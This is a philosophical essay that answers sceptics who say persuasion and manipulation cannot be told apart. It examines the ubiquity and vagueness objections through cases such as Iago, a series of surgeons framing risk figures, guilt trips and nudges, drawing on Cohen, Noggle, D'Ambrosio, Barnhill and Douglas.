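# Replies to the claim that persuasion and manipulation cannot be told apart

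## The distinction between persuasion and manipulation, and two objections to it

Persuasion and manipulation are both ways of getting people to think or act differently from how they otherwise would. Persuading a patient to accept treatment is part of a doctor's job, but manipulating the patient into it calls for an excuse. Many medical ethicists hold that manipulation undermines a patient's consent, critics of advertising and political campaigns accuse them of it, and legal scholars and regulators now apply the term to online platforms. Sceptics reply that these charges have no firm basis, because nobody can say in a principled way where persuasion stops and manipulation starts. They give two arguments, one based on how common non-rational influence is and the other on how blurred the boundary looks.

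### The terms

Influence is the broadest of these terms. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, the opening chapter of a book on manipulation, treats manipulative acts as a subset of all acts aimed at changing someone's beliefs, preferences, choices, emotions or moods. He adds that "influence" could be stretched to cover all human communication. Robert Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, starts with the related idea of power, using the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Physical force, coercion, manipulation and rational persuasion all fit that definition, so we can't tell which of the four someone used just from the fact that they changed another person's behaviour.

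Rational persuasion influences someone by offering reasons they can weigh for themselves. Coercion changes the person's options, typically by attaching a threat so serious that no one could reasonably expect a rational person to resist it. Some influence is neither, as in a medical example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) takes from a 1986 book by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A patient needs a drug. One physician convinces him that he needs it, and another coerces him into taking it. A third lets him see that she will be upset if he refuses, and he takes the drug to stay on good terms with her, though he is still not convinced that it is the best course. Faden, Beauchamp and King count the third physician's conduct as manipulation.

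Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually think objectionable. This leaves open whether everything between rational persuasion and coercion is manipulation or only some of it. Joel Rudinow, who wrote one of the first philosophical papers on the subject in 1978, reported that everyone he spoke to knew at once what he meant and had examples ready. But the exact definition is in dispute. Justin D'Ambrosio, in *Clouds and conceptual analysis*, guesses that the literature already contains some 20 definitions, and his own attempt to add one met many counterexamples.

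Non-rational influence affects a person by means other than giving a reason, such as mood, framing or charm. It differs from irrational influence. A cheerful greeting may make a clerk more helpful without corrupting the clerk's reasoning, whereas a fallacious argument engages that reasoning and corrupts it. A single remark can also combine a reason with non-rational influence, as when a friend gives sound advice in a warm voice.

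The word "manipulation" also has a use that lies outside the dispute. In Rudinow's best-known example, a man who has been refused admission to a psychiatric clinic climbs a water tower and makes a scene. The police talk him down, bring him back and suggest that the clinic keep him overnight. The man has deceived the police, which Noggle calls psychological manipulation. The admitting officer believes nothing false, but the man has arranged matters so that she has to let him in, which Noggle calls situational manipulation. Gerrymandering is also situational. Only psychological manipulation needs to be distinguished from persuasion, because only there does the manipulator work on the target's state of mind.

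### Five cases

Philosophers test their accounts of manipulation on examples, and five of them give a fair idea of the difficulty.

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago poses as Othello's loyal friend while using hints and a planted handkerchief to convince him that his wife is unfaithful. Othello ends up with false beliefs and unfounded jealousy. This is a paradigm case of manipulation, since nearly everyone who understands the word would apply it here.

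A health agency prints an accurate, graphic picture of a diseased lung on cigarette packets. Most smokers already know that smoking causes disease, so the picture gives them no new information and works mainly through fear and disgust. Few people would readily call it manipulation.

A surgeon who thinks an operation is the best course tells the patient that 90% of patients survive it. She could have said that 10% die. The two sentences report the same fact, but some evidence suggests that patients more often agree to surgery when they hear the first. People still disagree about whether the surgeon manipulates the patient if she chooses the first sentence for that reason.

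Irving wants Tonya to give up a plan, and having run out of reasons, he tries to make her feel guilty for preferring it. He doesn't hide his aim, and she knows what he is doing. Open guilt trips like this commonly count as manipulation, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if Tonya's plan were seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it might not be manipulative.

A job applicant wears a good suit to an interview to impress the interviewers, even though one day's clothes give them almost no rational basis for concluding what the applicant is like the rest of the year. It would be odd to call this manipulation, and Cohen remarks that it is usually called dressing appropriately.

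No simple test sorts the five cases. Iago and Irving get the same verdict, though only Iago hides what he is doing. The cigarette packet and the guilt trip both work on the emotions but get opposite verdicts. The surgeon, unlike Iago, says nothing false, but that has not been enough to clear her of manipulation.

### The ubiquity objection

The ubiquity objection is the claim that all persuasion contains non-rational influence, so that nobody can set manipulation apart from it. In steps:

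1. What separates manipulation from rational persuasion is that manipulation works, at least in part, by non-rational influence.
2. Every actual attempt to persuade someone also works in part by non-rational influence.
3. So every actual attempt to persuade has the feature that premise 1 offers as the mark of manipulation.
4. A feature that every attempt at persuasion has cannot separate manipulation from persuasion.
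5. So there is no principled way to separate them.

Premise 1 has a long history. Cohen traces the contrast to Plato's separation of dialectic from rhetoric. He says that probably the most popular account of manipulation is that it "bypasses or subverts" a person's reason.

The material for premise 2 also comes largely from Cohen, who describes the first hour of an ordinary day. You have set your alarm clock ten minutes fast to hurry yourself up. Your toothpaste contains an inert whitener, added only to make you associate the toothpaste with white teeth. On the news, a leader gives a speech whose wording, backdrop and timing professionals have tailored for effect. Charity appeals arrive in the post with photographs chosen to arouse pity. You tell your small daughter that dressing faster than you will show she is "truly a grown up", and on the stairs you give your bad-tempered landlord a bigger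 smile than you feel. Cohen calls all of these manipulations. Noggle made a milder version of the point in an earlier paper, *Manipulative Actions*, which observes that people who would never assault or steal from anyone often manipulate their friends and families.

A catalogue of this kind shows that non-rational influence is common, but Premise 2 covers every attempt to persuade. An argument about language supports this broader claim. The words "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a sneer. Cohen points out that the hearer can tell which it is from the performance around the words, and does not assess that performance as a reason. All speech depends on such signals, so if using them amounts to bypassing reason, then "all of language is manipulation". Cohen offers this as a reduction to absurdity of the bypassing definition, but a sceptic can run the same argument and accept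 its conclusion. In the book's next chapter, *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025), Cohen describes rational persuasion and influence without argument as so enmeshed that they are often two sides of the same coin.

The surgeon, for example, has no neutral way to state the risk. She has to describe it as a chance of survival or a chance of death, and if she gives both, she has to put one first. Cafeteria managers are in the same position, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because something has to go on the shelf at eye level.

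In a 2005 paper, the moral philosopher Sarah Buss argued that manipulation and deception are pervasive in human life and "often quite benign and even valuable", with the cultivation of romantic love as her chief example. She mainly asked whether respect for autonomy explains what is wrong with manipulation, but a sceptic can use her observation that people would not want to be rid of all manipulation.

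### The vagueness objection

The vagueness objection is that there is no real distinction between persuasion and manipulation because no boundary between them can be found. It requires a series of cases, but no premise about how much non-rational influence there is.

The first surgeon in a series hands the patient both figures on a printed sheet, explains where they come from and gives her a week to decide. The second does the same but reads out the survival figure first. The third reads it out with an encouraging smile. The fourth mentions only the survival figure unless the patient asks for the other, and the fifth adds a true story about a man who was playing tennis again within months. The sixth chooses that story because she knows that this patient dreads growing old. The seventh remarks that the patient's children would surely want her to go ahead, and the eighth repeats the remark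 whenever the patient hesitates, until she is ashamed of hesitating. The last invents a telephone call in which the children begged the surgeon to operate. Anyone who finds a step too large can add more surgeons in between.

The argument then runs:

1. The first surgeon persuades if anyone does, and the last manipulates if anyone does.
2. Neighbours in the series differ so little that no single step could turn persuasion into manipulation.
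3. So there is no point in the series at which persuasion ends and manipulation begins.
4. A real distinction between persuasion and manipulation would require such a point.
5. So there is no real distinction between them.

This has the same form as the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, and no single removal seems to stop it from being a heap.

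Several writers describe manipulation and persuasion in ways that favour premise 2. Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, placed ways of getting people to act on a spectrum of force, from outright compulsion through coercion, manipulation and persuasion to simple requests. His spectrum measures only the amount of pressure. The surgeons in the series vary in several ways at once: how much they leave out, how closely they fit the appeal to the patient's weak points, how hard they press and whether what they say is true. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that "manipulation" is vague along several dimensions in this way, and is tied to a list of features, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Cohen, in *Manipulation* (2025), develops a similar idea into a cluster account, on which people apply the word according to how closely a case resembles clear examples. Noggle, who thinks a definition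 is worth having, concedes that the line between manipulation and persuasion is often unclear.

None of this makes Buss or Cohen a sceptic. Buss asks why manipulation is wrong when it is wrong, which presupposes that some acts are manipulation and that people can identify them. Her central example, as Clancy Martin and Alan Strudler (2012) recount in *Much Ado About Truth*, is a very clear case: Johannes, in Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*, wins Cordelia's love by deceiving her about his future and theirs, then abandons her. Cohen's continuum has clear manipulation at one end and clearly non-manipulative influence at the other. He does sometimes classify similar cases differently. He lists choosing clothes to impress possible collaborators among the manipulations of an ordinary morning, but a few pages later he says that wearing a suit to an interview is normally not manipulation. He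 allows that the suit might count as manipulative under some descriptions, as one would expect of a case some way in from the end of the continuum.

### What "a principled distinction" can mean

Both objections conclude that there is no principled or real distinction, and the phrase can mean at least three things.

To say that persuasion and manipulation can be told apart can mean that some cases of each are clear. Iago manipulates and the surgeon with the printed sheet does not, and anyone who said the opposite would seem not to understand the word "manipulate".

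A more demanding reading requires an explanatory feature, one that only manipulative acts have and that explains why the cases fall where they do. Four families of reply propose different candidates, namely that the influence is hidden, that it would not survive disclosure, that it tricks the target, and that it interferes with the target's response to reasons. Clear verdicts about cases do not guarantee that any such feature exists. Cohen illustrates this with two stories about a party. David hopes to meet Dina's friend there, and he tells Dina, truthfully, that people worth knowing for her career will be going. In the first story, Dina has asked him whether she should go. In the second, he seeks her out, knowing that she is attracted to him. Cohen judges that David manipulates her only in the second story, though his advice is equally good in both and his ulterior motive is the same. Cohen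 is testing a definition by the philosopher Moti Gorin, and nothing in it implies that it matters who started the conversation. He argues that readers who share his verdicts are relying on a sense of manipulation they had before they read the definition.

Finally, a principled distinction can mean a sharp line, so that every act falls definitely on one side or the other. A sharp line need not explain anything. If a hospital required its surgeons to state both figures, deaths first, it would be clear who had broken the rule but not whether they had manipulated anyone. A feature can also explain why acts are manipulative without drawing a sharp line. If manipulation consisted in arousing more fear than the danger warrants, that would explain many verdicts, but because fear comes in degrees, some warnings would be impossible to classify.

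The ubiquity objection challenges the explanatory feature, on the grounds that the most popular candidate, non-rational influence, is everywhere. The vagueness objection challenges the sharp line. It threatens the clear cases only through its fourth premise, that a real distinction requires a point where one thing turns into the other. A reply may therefore establish one kind of distinction without establishing the others. Pointing to Iago and the printed sheet provides clear cases, but it doesn't help the surgeon decide whether to say "90% survive". A feature that comes in degrees would give her something to look for in her own conduct, though it may not settle at which surgeon in the series manipulation begins.

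## Does a blurred boundary remove the distinction?

The standard reply to the vagueness objection is that there can be clear cases even if there are also borderline ones. Someone who gives this reply can accept that there is no particular surgeon in the series with whom manipulation begins. They reject premise 4, which says that a real distinction would require such a point. Iago still manipulates Othello, whatever we decide about the middle of the series. The philosophers Jongepier and Klenk open *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022) with his plot as a paradigm case.

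### The small-step argument

Philosophers call the puzzle of the heap and arguments like it sorites arguments, after the Greek word for heap. Suppose a man has 100,000 hairs, which is about normal. He isn't bald, and pulling out one hair never turns a man who isn't bald into one who is. If that step is repeated 100,000 times, it follows that a man with no hair isn't bald. Similarly, a four-year-old is not an adult, and no single day turns a child into an adult, so by the same reasoning that person is still a child some 13,000 days later, at forty.

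When applied to the surgeons, the steps imply that the last one, who invents a telephone call, merely persuades her patient. Started from the other end, they imply that the surgeon with the printed sheet is a manipulator. Nobody believes either conclusion, and the sceptic avoids both by concluding only that there is no real distinction. But that conclusion depends on premise 4, which is not specific to manipulation. If a real distinction requires a point where one thing turns into the other, then there is no real distinction between bald men and men with hair, or between adults and children.

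A determined sceptic could accept all that, but he would then have given no reason to think charges of manipulation are any worse founded than the rule that children can't vote. Legislatures that set adulthood at eighteen don't suppose that people change overnight. They need to draw a line somewhere, and several nearby ages would also do.

Philosophers still disagree about where the small-step argument goes wrong. Epistemicists hold that one hair does make the difference and that nobody can know which, so they would reject premise 2 and say that one of the surgeons is the first manipulator. Supervaluationists call a statement true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. Each way of making "manipulate" precise puts the line somewhere in the series, so it is true that there is a line, though not true of any particular surgeon that the line falls at her. Degree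 theorists say that "she manipulates him" becomes slightly truer with each surgeon, and that the slight changes add up. All three views keep the verdicts on the first and last surgeons, so the reply doesn't depend on which view is right.

However, this reply doesn't establish how large the grey area is. For "adult", it covers a few years. If for "manipulation" it covered most advertising, campaign speeches and bedside conversations, the distinction would be real but not very useful. The small-step argument can't show that the grey area is that large, because anyone can construct a gradual series across a narrow gap as easily as across a wide one. Showing it would require evidence about how people classify actual cases, including how often annotators agree.

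### Degrees, combinations and clouds

Baldness is a fairly simple example because it depends mostly on one quantity. Some features of manipulation, such as pressure and exaggeration, also come in degrees. If manipulation depended only on these, we could at least rank acts of influence from less to more manipulative, even if we couldn't say where to draw the line.

Ackerman describes a more complicated kind of vagueness, which she calls "combinatorial vagueness". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she connects manipulation with inhibited deliberation, unethicalness, deceptiveness, playing on non-rational impulses, shrewdness and pressure, among other features. If each of those six is either present or absent, there are 64 combinations. Someone could know which features an act had and still not know whether that combination made it manipulation. Two acts of manipulation might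 even have no listed feature in common. A swindler's smooth lie is deceptive and shrewd, while a teenager who nags for a new phone may use only pressure. So on Ackerman's view, measuring the features more exactly wouldn't remove the blur, and it is a mistake to look for one feature shared by every case.

D'Ambrosio reached a different diagnosis after audiences attacked his own definition. He had defined manipulation as intentional, covertly non-cooperative influence, which makes manipulators a kind of false friend. People at his talks called this "obviously wrong" and "ridiculous", but each had a different definition. He now thinks there is no uniquely correct definition. The conventions of English allow a range of definitions that agree on many ordinary cases and disagree on borderline ones. One may require that a manipulator act intentionally and another may not. Both include every intentional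 manipulator, so people don't notice the difference until someone describes an unintentional one.

The two definitions disagree about whether manipulation requires any intention, not about how much is enough, so this isn't ordinary vagueness. D'Ambrosio compares it to what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called open texture, the idea that however carefully we define a word, a strange case will eventually force us to make a decision. Until then, several definitions are available, and we should pick one for a purpose and judge it by how well it serves that purpose.

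D'Ambrosio supports this partly by pointing to how much people disagree about definitions. That is not very strong evidence, since native speakers also argue about how to state grammar rules that they all follow without difficulty. His better argument is that paradigm cases can't fix the meaning of "manipulation" in the way that samples of gold fix the meaning of "gold". Practically all the candidate definitions already include the paradigm cases, he says, so these cases can't favour one definition over another.

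### Three definitions and five cases

We can use the five cases to check how far different definitions of manipulation agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes three that differ enough to make the check worthwhile. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Noggle (1996) defines it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them, as the influencer sees those ideals, for instance by inducing a false belief or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Rudinow (1978) defines it as an attempt to influence someone's behaviour by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness.

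| Case | Hidden influence | Falling short of ideals | Deception or a supposed weakness | Verdict on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iago | Yes | Yes | Yes | Manipulation |
| Cigarette packet | No | No | No | Not manipulation |
| Surgeon who says "90% survive" for its effect | Yes | Depends on whether she thinks the wording misleads | Yes | None |
| Irving's guilt trip | No | Depends on whether he thinks the guilt is deserved | Yes, if he is counting on Tonya's being prone to guilt | None |
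| Interview suit | No | Depends on whether the applicant thinks the impression is accurate | Arguable | None |

The surgeon is a manipulator on the hidden influence account because patients rarely notice that the wording has affected them. She is probably one on Rudinow's definition too, if susceptibility to wording is a weakness. But she may sincerely think that her patient ought to be considering survival, in which case she isn't trying to make his thinking worse by her own standards, and the third account doesn't count her as a manipulator. The packet isn't manipulative on any of the three accounts, because the agency hides nothing, believes the fear is deserved, and relies on a fear of disease, which is hardly a weakness.

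Only Iago and the packet get a stable verdict, and even the packet's verdict depends on which definitions we include. The ubiquity objection attacks a definition that counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. If we added that definition, the packet would count as manipulation. D'Ambrosio's view therefore needs a criterion for which definitions belong in the cloud.

Guilt trips are a harder case for someone who thinks the boundary is a cloud of legitimate definitions. People commonly and fairly confidently call open guilt trips manipulation, but the hidden influence account excludes them. A believer in the cloud can reply that this is an edge case on which legitimate definitions disagree, while a critic of the hidden influence account will call it a counterexample. If ordinary speakers agree about guilt trips much more than philosophers' definitions do, the critic has the stronger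 argument, because a definition that conflicts with settled usage was never admissible. Legitimate definitions can therefore differ only on cases where usage is unsettled.

### Cohen's cluster account

Jongepier and Klenk observe that most philosophical work on manipulation proceeds by conceptual analysis. Philosophers propose necessary and sufficient conditions and test them against cases that people intuitively call manipulation. Cohen thinks every such analysis of manipulation has arguably failed, so he prefers a cluster account. On this account, cases of manipulation share a family resemblance, and the more of his criteria a case meets, the closer it is to a prototype.

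Cohen lists ten criteria, none of them necessary. Two are the kind and intensity of the influencer's intention. Four concern the method: whether the influencer gets into the target's head, exploits a psychological vulnerability, bypasses or subverts rational control, or is less than transparent. Three more are the effect on the target, whether the influencer acts for his own sake, and whether he makes the target a pawn in some grand plan. The last is a low baseline expectation of influence, which means that an act looks more manipulative when people wouldn't expect that sort of influence in the situation.

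Iago meets nearly all ten. He works on Othello relentlessly, knows and exploits his jealousy, hides what he is doing, and ruins him for purposes of his own. The job applicant also acts for his own sake and hopes to affect the interviewers by something other than argument, but everyone expects candidates to dress up. The baseline criterion may also explain why David manipulates Dina only when he seeks her out, since someone who asks for advice about a party expects to get some.

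Cohen uses a metaphor he calls "mechanification" to explain why the ten criteria belong together. People see an act as manipulation when they see one person as operating another like a machine, as in the phrase "pushing someone's buttons". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regards the metaphor as "constitutive of the concept of manipulation", and how well it fits an act depends on the degree to which the act meets the criteria, which is why his continuum has no clear boundaries.

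Cohen thinks mixtures of argument and non-argumentative influence are often unremarkable, but that as their details change they reach a threshold at which people begin to perceive manipulation. The surgeons illustrate how this might happen. The fifth adds a true story about tennis, which most observers would probably not see as manipulation. The sixth picks that story because she knows what this patient dreads, so she is exploiting a vulnerability. By the eighth, the influence is also more intense. An observer might begin to see the surgeon as a machine operator at any point around these cases.

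Cohen therefore keeps the clear cases and gives up the sharp line. It is less obvious whether he also gives up an explanatory feature, because if we can aptly see all manipulative acts, and no others, as operating a person like a machine, the metaphor looks rather like a necessary and sufficient condition. Cohen can reply that the metaphor isn't an independent test. To decide whether it fits the sixth surgeon, we have to go back to the vulnerability, the concealment and the other factors, and there is no rule for weighing them. That reply seems right, but it also means that the metaphor does little to help the surgeon decide what to say.

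Cohen's appeal to perception raises a further difficulty. He holds that the perception constitutes the concept, because the relevant details interact in too many ways for a formula to capture. Suppose two observers know everything about the sixth surgeon, and one sees manipulation where the other sees good bedside manner. If perception constitutes the concept, it is hard to see how either could be mistaken. That may be the correct result in the middle of the series, but it would be a bad one at the ends, since someone who watched Iago and saw only friendly advice would be missing something about Iago. Cohen needs to rely on the perceptions of competent and informed observers, and he would presumably point to his criteria again to say what they are competent at detecting.

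### Noggle's reply

Noggle discussed Cohen's theory in March 2026, when he revised his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The *Journal of Practical Ethics* scheduled an exchange for September 2026 in which he and Cohen each introduce their own view and respond to the other's. Noggle's contribution includes a commentary titled *Reflections on Cohen's Account of Manipulation*.

In the encyclopedia entry, Noggle calls Cohen's analysis by far the most sophisticated defence of the claim that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions captures manipulation, but he objects to how much Cohen includes. Cohen counts many harmless influences as manipulation, such as calming someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier, and concludes that manipulation isn't even typically bad. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* (2026), he calls it a "social lubricant".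 Noggle concedes that the concept is probably fuzzy enough to allow so broad a use, but he thinks this use leaves out part of what people ordinarily mean, because when we call an influence manipulation we are usually criticising it. A neutral definition also wouldn't settle the moral question, since we would still have to explain why the wrongful manipulations are wrong.

These points count against Cohen's moral neutrality more than against the idea of a cluster. Ackerman's list includes unethicalness, so a cluster can have a negative tone built into it. Noggle's caution about a different kind of theory is a more serious problem for the cluster idea. Some philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, and Noggle thinks we should accept two irreducibly different kinds "only reluctantly", after a good faith effort to find what they have in common. If he is right, the same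 caution applies to a list of ten criteria. Cohen argues partly from the failure of earlier definitions, so one definition that worked would remove that part of his case. Noggle offers his Mistake Account as that definition, though Cohen disputes what it says about pressure.

### What paradigm cases can show

Pointing to Iago and to the first surgeon is a fair answer to the claim that manipulation is simply persuasion that the speaker dislikes. Such answers can fail, since people once pointed with equal confidence to clear cases of witches. But calling a woman a witch attributed magical powers to her that she didn't have. Iago really does lie, plant the handkerchief and pretend to be a friend. Those facts distinguish him from a surgeon who hands over both figures, whatever word we use for the difference.

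Cohen accepts all this, so pointing to paradigm cases is no argument against him. He denies that one feature explains them, and comparing Iago with the first surgeon can't show that he is wrong. Iago hides his influence, tricks Othello, exploits his jealousy and damages his reasoning, while the surgeon does none of these things. A theory based on any one of those features would classify both cases correctly. To find out which feature matters, we need cases that have some of the features but not others. That is why philosophers keep returning to open guilt trips. If Irving manipulates Tonya while she knows exactly what he is doing, then manipulation does not have to be hidden, even though Iago's is.

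### Doing without a definition

Cohen and Ackerman think that no definition by necessary and sufficient conditions is possible. Other philosophers think ethics can manage without one. Anne Barnhill offered a definition in 2014 but left open whether manipulation must be intentional, which "depends upon who you ask" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). In her 2022 chapter in the collection edited by Jongepier and Klenk, she argues that whether some online influence is really manipulation may not be the most useful question for philosophers. She thinks we should instead find out what concern people are expressing when they use the word, then ask whether influence with that feature is a problem, and why.

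On this approach, the complaint against the surgeon might be that she relied on an effect of wording that has nothing to do with the patient's prospects. We can then ask whether that is objectionable when she believes the operation is best for him, and whether giving both figures would resolve the complaint. We can ask these questions without deciding whether to call her a manipulator, so the vagueness of the word "manipulation" does not hinder this kind of inquiry.

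Barnhill's method is still open to the ubiquity objection. If we object that the surgeon used a non-rational influence, the sceptic will reply that everyone does, so the method needs a more specific complaint. It also helps less when a rule already uses the word "manipulation". A hospital whose consent policy forbids manipulation has to interpret the word somehow, even if only roughly. Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough for that. Barnhill's approach thus preserves principled differences between particular kinds of influence, without showing that they amount to a single difference between manipulation and persuasion.

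Sophie Gibert (2023) likewise denies that we must define manipulation in order to answer important moral questions about it. She criticizes what she calls the Reasoning View, which holds that wrongful manipulation is wrong because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences the manipulated person's practical reasoning. In her abstract, she calls this a poor formula for generating examples of wrongful manipulation. She also rejects the idea behind it, that manipulating people is wrong when and because it stops them from acting autonomously.

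If Gibert is right, the blurred boundary between rational and non-rational influence matters much less for ethics, because the wrongness never depended on it. A sceptic could show that the surgeon's patient was responding partly to wording without showing anything about whether the surgeon wronged him. But some other consideration then has to separate the wrongful cases from the rest, and it will have grey areas of its own. Gibert also still needs clear examples such as Iago, more than she needs a definition, since nobody can ask why wrongful manipulation is wrong without some idea of which acts to explain.

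### Defining manipulation as wrongful influence

In 2014, Allen Wood argued against building wrongness into the definition of manipulation, for example by defining it as wrongful influence other than coercion. Such a definition would give all manipulative acts something in common that no innocent act of persuasion has, but Wood compares it to defining murder as wrongful homicide. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that moral argument should identify objective facts that give us reasons to condemn or approve of something, and that it is better to use words like "manipulation" and "coercion" for those facts.

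Suppose the surgeon wonders whether it would be wrong to mention only the survival figure, and a colleague tells her it would be, because it would be manipulative. As Wood uses the word, the colleague has pointed to some fact about her conduct that counts against it. If manipulation just means wrongful influence, the colleague's reason only repeats that it would be wrong.

Some manipulation also seems justified. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an interrogator who manipulates her into revealing its location. If manipulation is wrongful by definition, then either Irving hasn't manipulated her or he shouldn't have done it, and both are hard to believe. A defender of the definition could answer that his act is wrong to some extent but that the lives he saves outweigh this. That answers the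 example but not Wood's complaint, since we would still want to know which fact about the act makes it wrong to that extent.

Moral judgement is hard to keep out altogether, however. If Tonya's plan were seriously immoral, the natural reason not to count Irving's guilt trip as manipulation would be that she ought to feel guilty, which is a moral judgement. Most philosophers share Wood's dislike of fully moralised definitions, but many are willing to define manipulation by something we have separate reason to object to, such as deception. This helps to explain why the word sounds like an accusation. A fully moralised definition wouldn't have helped with vagueness anyway, because it is no easier to say at which surgeon the conduct becomes wrong than at which it becomes manipulation.

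## Does unavoidable non-rational influence excuse deliberate manipulation?

The ubiquity objection relies on the claim that all persuasion contains some non-rational influence. One reply is that non-rational influence is not the same thing as manipulation. Another accepts that everything we say carries some non-rational influence, but denies that this permits anyone to use it deliberately. The two replies are compatible. We need the first to defend the distinction between persuasion and manipulation, but the second may be enough to support a complaint against a particular manipulator.

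### What "bypassing reason" can mean

People who equate manipulation with non-rational influence often say that it "bypasses" reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers several ways to make this precise and finds problems with each.

On a strict reading, an influence bypasses reason if it changes what someone does without any input from their deliberation. The usual example is a subliminal message, "Drink Coke", that makes people buy Coke without thinking about it. Real subliminal advertising is almost certainly much less effective, but if it did work that way, it would be a clear case of manipulation. Unfortunately, hardly anything else would count. Irving's guilt trip doesn't bypass Tonya's deliberation, since she has to think about her plan to feel guilty about it. Nagging, peer pressure and making her doubt her own judgement fail the strict test too. So does Iago's deception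 of Othello, because Othello never stops reasoning, even though he reasons from planted evidence.

On a loose reading, an influence bypasses reason if it brings anything non-rational into someone's deliberation. This covers Irving and Iago, but also the picture of the diseased lung, the interview suit, and even some moral arguments. A father who asks his son how he would feel if someone took his bicycle is appealing to the Golden Rule, and is probably relying on the boy's feelings more than on any fact. It is hard to believe that all such appeals are manipulative.

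A defender of the loose reading could call the suit and the picture harmless manipulation, but she would then have to explain what makes other manipulation harmful, which was the original question. Or she could widen "reason" so that some emotions count as rational. This is attractive, since fear is a sensible response to lung disease. But she would have to say which appeals to emotion are rational, and "bypassing reason" was supposed to be the test for that.

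The sceptic is therefore right about this definition, but that rules out a principled distinction only if non-rational influence is the only feature that could provide one. Some philosophers who give up on bypassing keep the idea that manipulation makes the target's thinking worse. A definition based on this idea would separate the picture of the lung from Iago's hints, even though both work on the emotions, because the picture may bring a smoker's fear closer to the real danger while the hints take Othello's jealousy further from the facts. It would also answer Cohen's argument about language, because a tone of voice isn't a reason but helps the hearer understand what the speaker means. Those who give this reply still need a definition that holds up against its own counterexamples.

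### The crowded subway car

The debate about nudges includes a practical version of the ubiquity objection. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the word "nudge" for a subtle, non-coercive influence that someone deliberately builds into a decision so that people will choose better. Some defenders of nudges argue that influence is inevitable, and ask how it can be manipulative for the surgeon and the cafeteria manager to choose deliberately if they have no neutral option.

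The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. A rival for the job is in the same car, and Jones uses the crush to bump him out of the door just as it closes, so that he will be late. The rival was bound to get bumped by somebody, but that doesn't excuse Jones. Similarly, the fact that we can't escape all unintended non-rational influence doesn't by itself make it legitimate to use non-rational influence on purpose.

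The story shows that the inference is bad, but not that the surgeon does anything wrong. Her situation differs from Jones's in two ways. Jones harms his rival for his own benefit, while the surgeon is trying to help her patient. Jones could also have travelled to his interview without aiming at anyone, but the surgeon has to choose some words to describe the operation. Once she has read the research on framing, she can't choose them without knowing their likely effect.

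I don't think the point about choosing words helps her much.

She must say something, but she doesn't have to choose the sentence for its effect on the answer. She could give both figures in the order on the hospital's form, or toss a coin. The wording will have some effect either way, but using that effect to get the decision she wants is optional, as Jones's shove was. A defender of nudges can fairly ask why anyone would prefer a coin toss to a good surgeon's judgement, but this defends the nudge by its benefits, which would be the same if the nudge were avoidable.

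The difference in motive is more serious, but Massimo Renzo, whose 2025 paper *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* makes an argument similar to the subway story, has an answer to it. He defines manipulation as intentional interference with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so someone who fills a shelf at random manipulates nobody. He also thinks that someone who manipulates you for your own good still imposes an end on you, namely that you should get what is good for you. So if the surgeon's wording does interfere with her patient's efforts to respond to reasons, her kindness doesn't remove the patient's complaint.

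### The mere substitution defence

A more careful defence of nudges claims that they add nothing new to the situation. Thomas Douglas (2022), in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, sets it out roughly like this:

1. A typical nudge influences people's choices only in ways of a kind that would have been present without it.
2. An intervention doesn't wrong people if it influences their choices only in ways of a kind that would have been present without it.
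3. So a typical nudge doesn't wrong people.

A lot depends on what counts as a new kind of influence. If Jack stocks the shelf on Tuesday instead of Jill on Wednesday, the influence on customers changes slightly, but hardly in kind. Douglas therefore counts a difference as one of kind only if it makes the new influence more morally problematic than the old one.

Douglas then compares two cafeterias. In one, the staff put the healthiest food at eye level. In the other, they spray a safe drug into the air that gives anyone who inhales it a mild desire for the flavours of vegetables. The spray is visible, and people generally know that some cafeterias use it, but the staff don't draw attention to it or ask for consent. He expects most people to find the spray more troubling than the food placement, and many philosophers to think that it wrongs the customers.

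Yet the mere substitution defence seems to excuse the spray as well. Chemistry already influences all our choices. How thirsty you are, for example, depends partly on the level of a hormone in your brain, which depends on how much salt you have eaten. So the spray only replaces some chemical influences with others. A defender of nudges may object that the staff released the drug on purpose, and that it pushes customers towards different food. But staff also rearrange the shelf on purpose, in the hope of changing what people eat. The defender has already said that these differences don't matter for the shelf, so can't easily use them to condemn the spray.

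Perhaps the drug's influence is stronger, or feels different. Douglas replies that we can imagine a weaker drug, and that nudges also change the strength of an influence. If the staff had stocked the shelves to save time, bottled water might have ended up at eye level, and it probably wouldn't have attracted customers in quite the way healthy food does.

A more promising suggestion is that the drug acts directly on people's bodies and so infringes their right to bodily integrity. Douglas answers that this right normally rests on a deeper one, such as a right to personal autonomy, which opponents of nudging say nudges infringe too. Defenders of nudging would have to explain why altering someone's motives through their lungs violates autonomy but altering them through their eyes does not. Douglas allows that there may be an explanation, but says defenders still have to find it.

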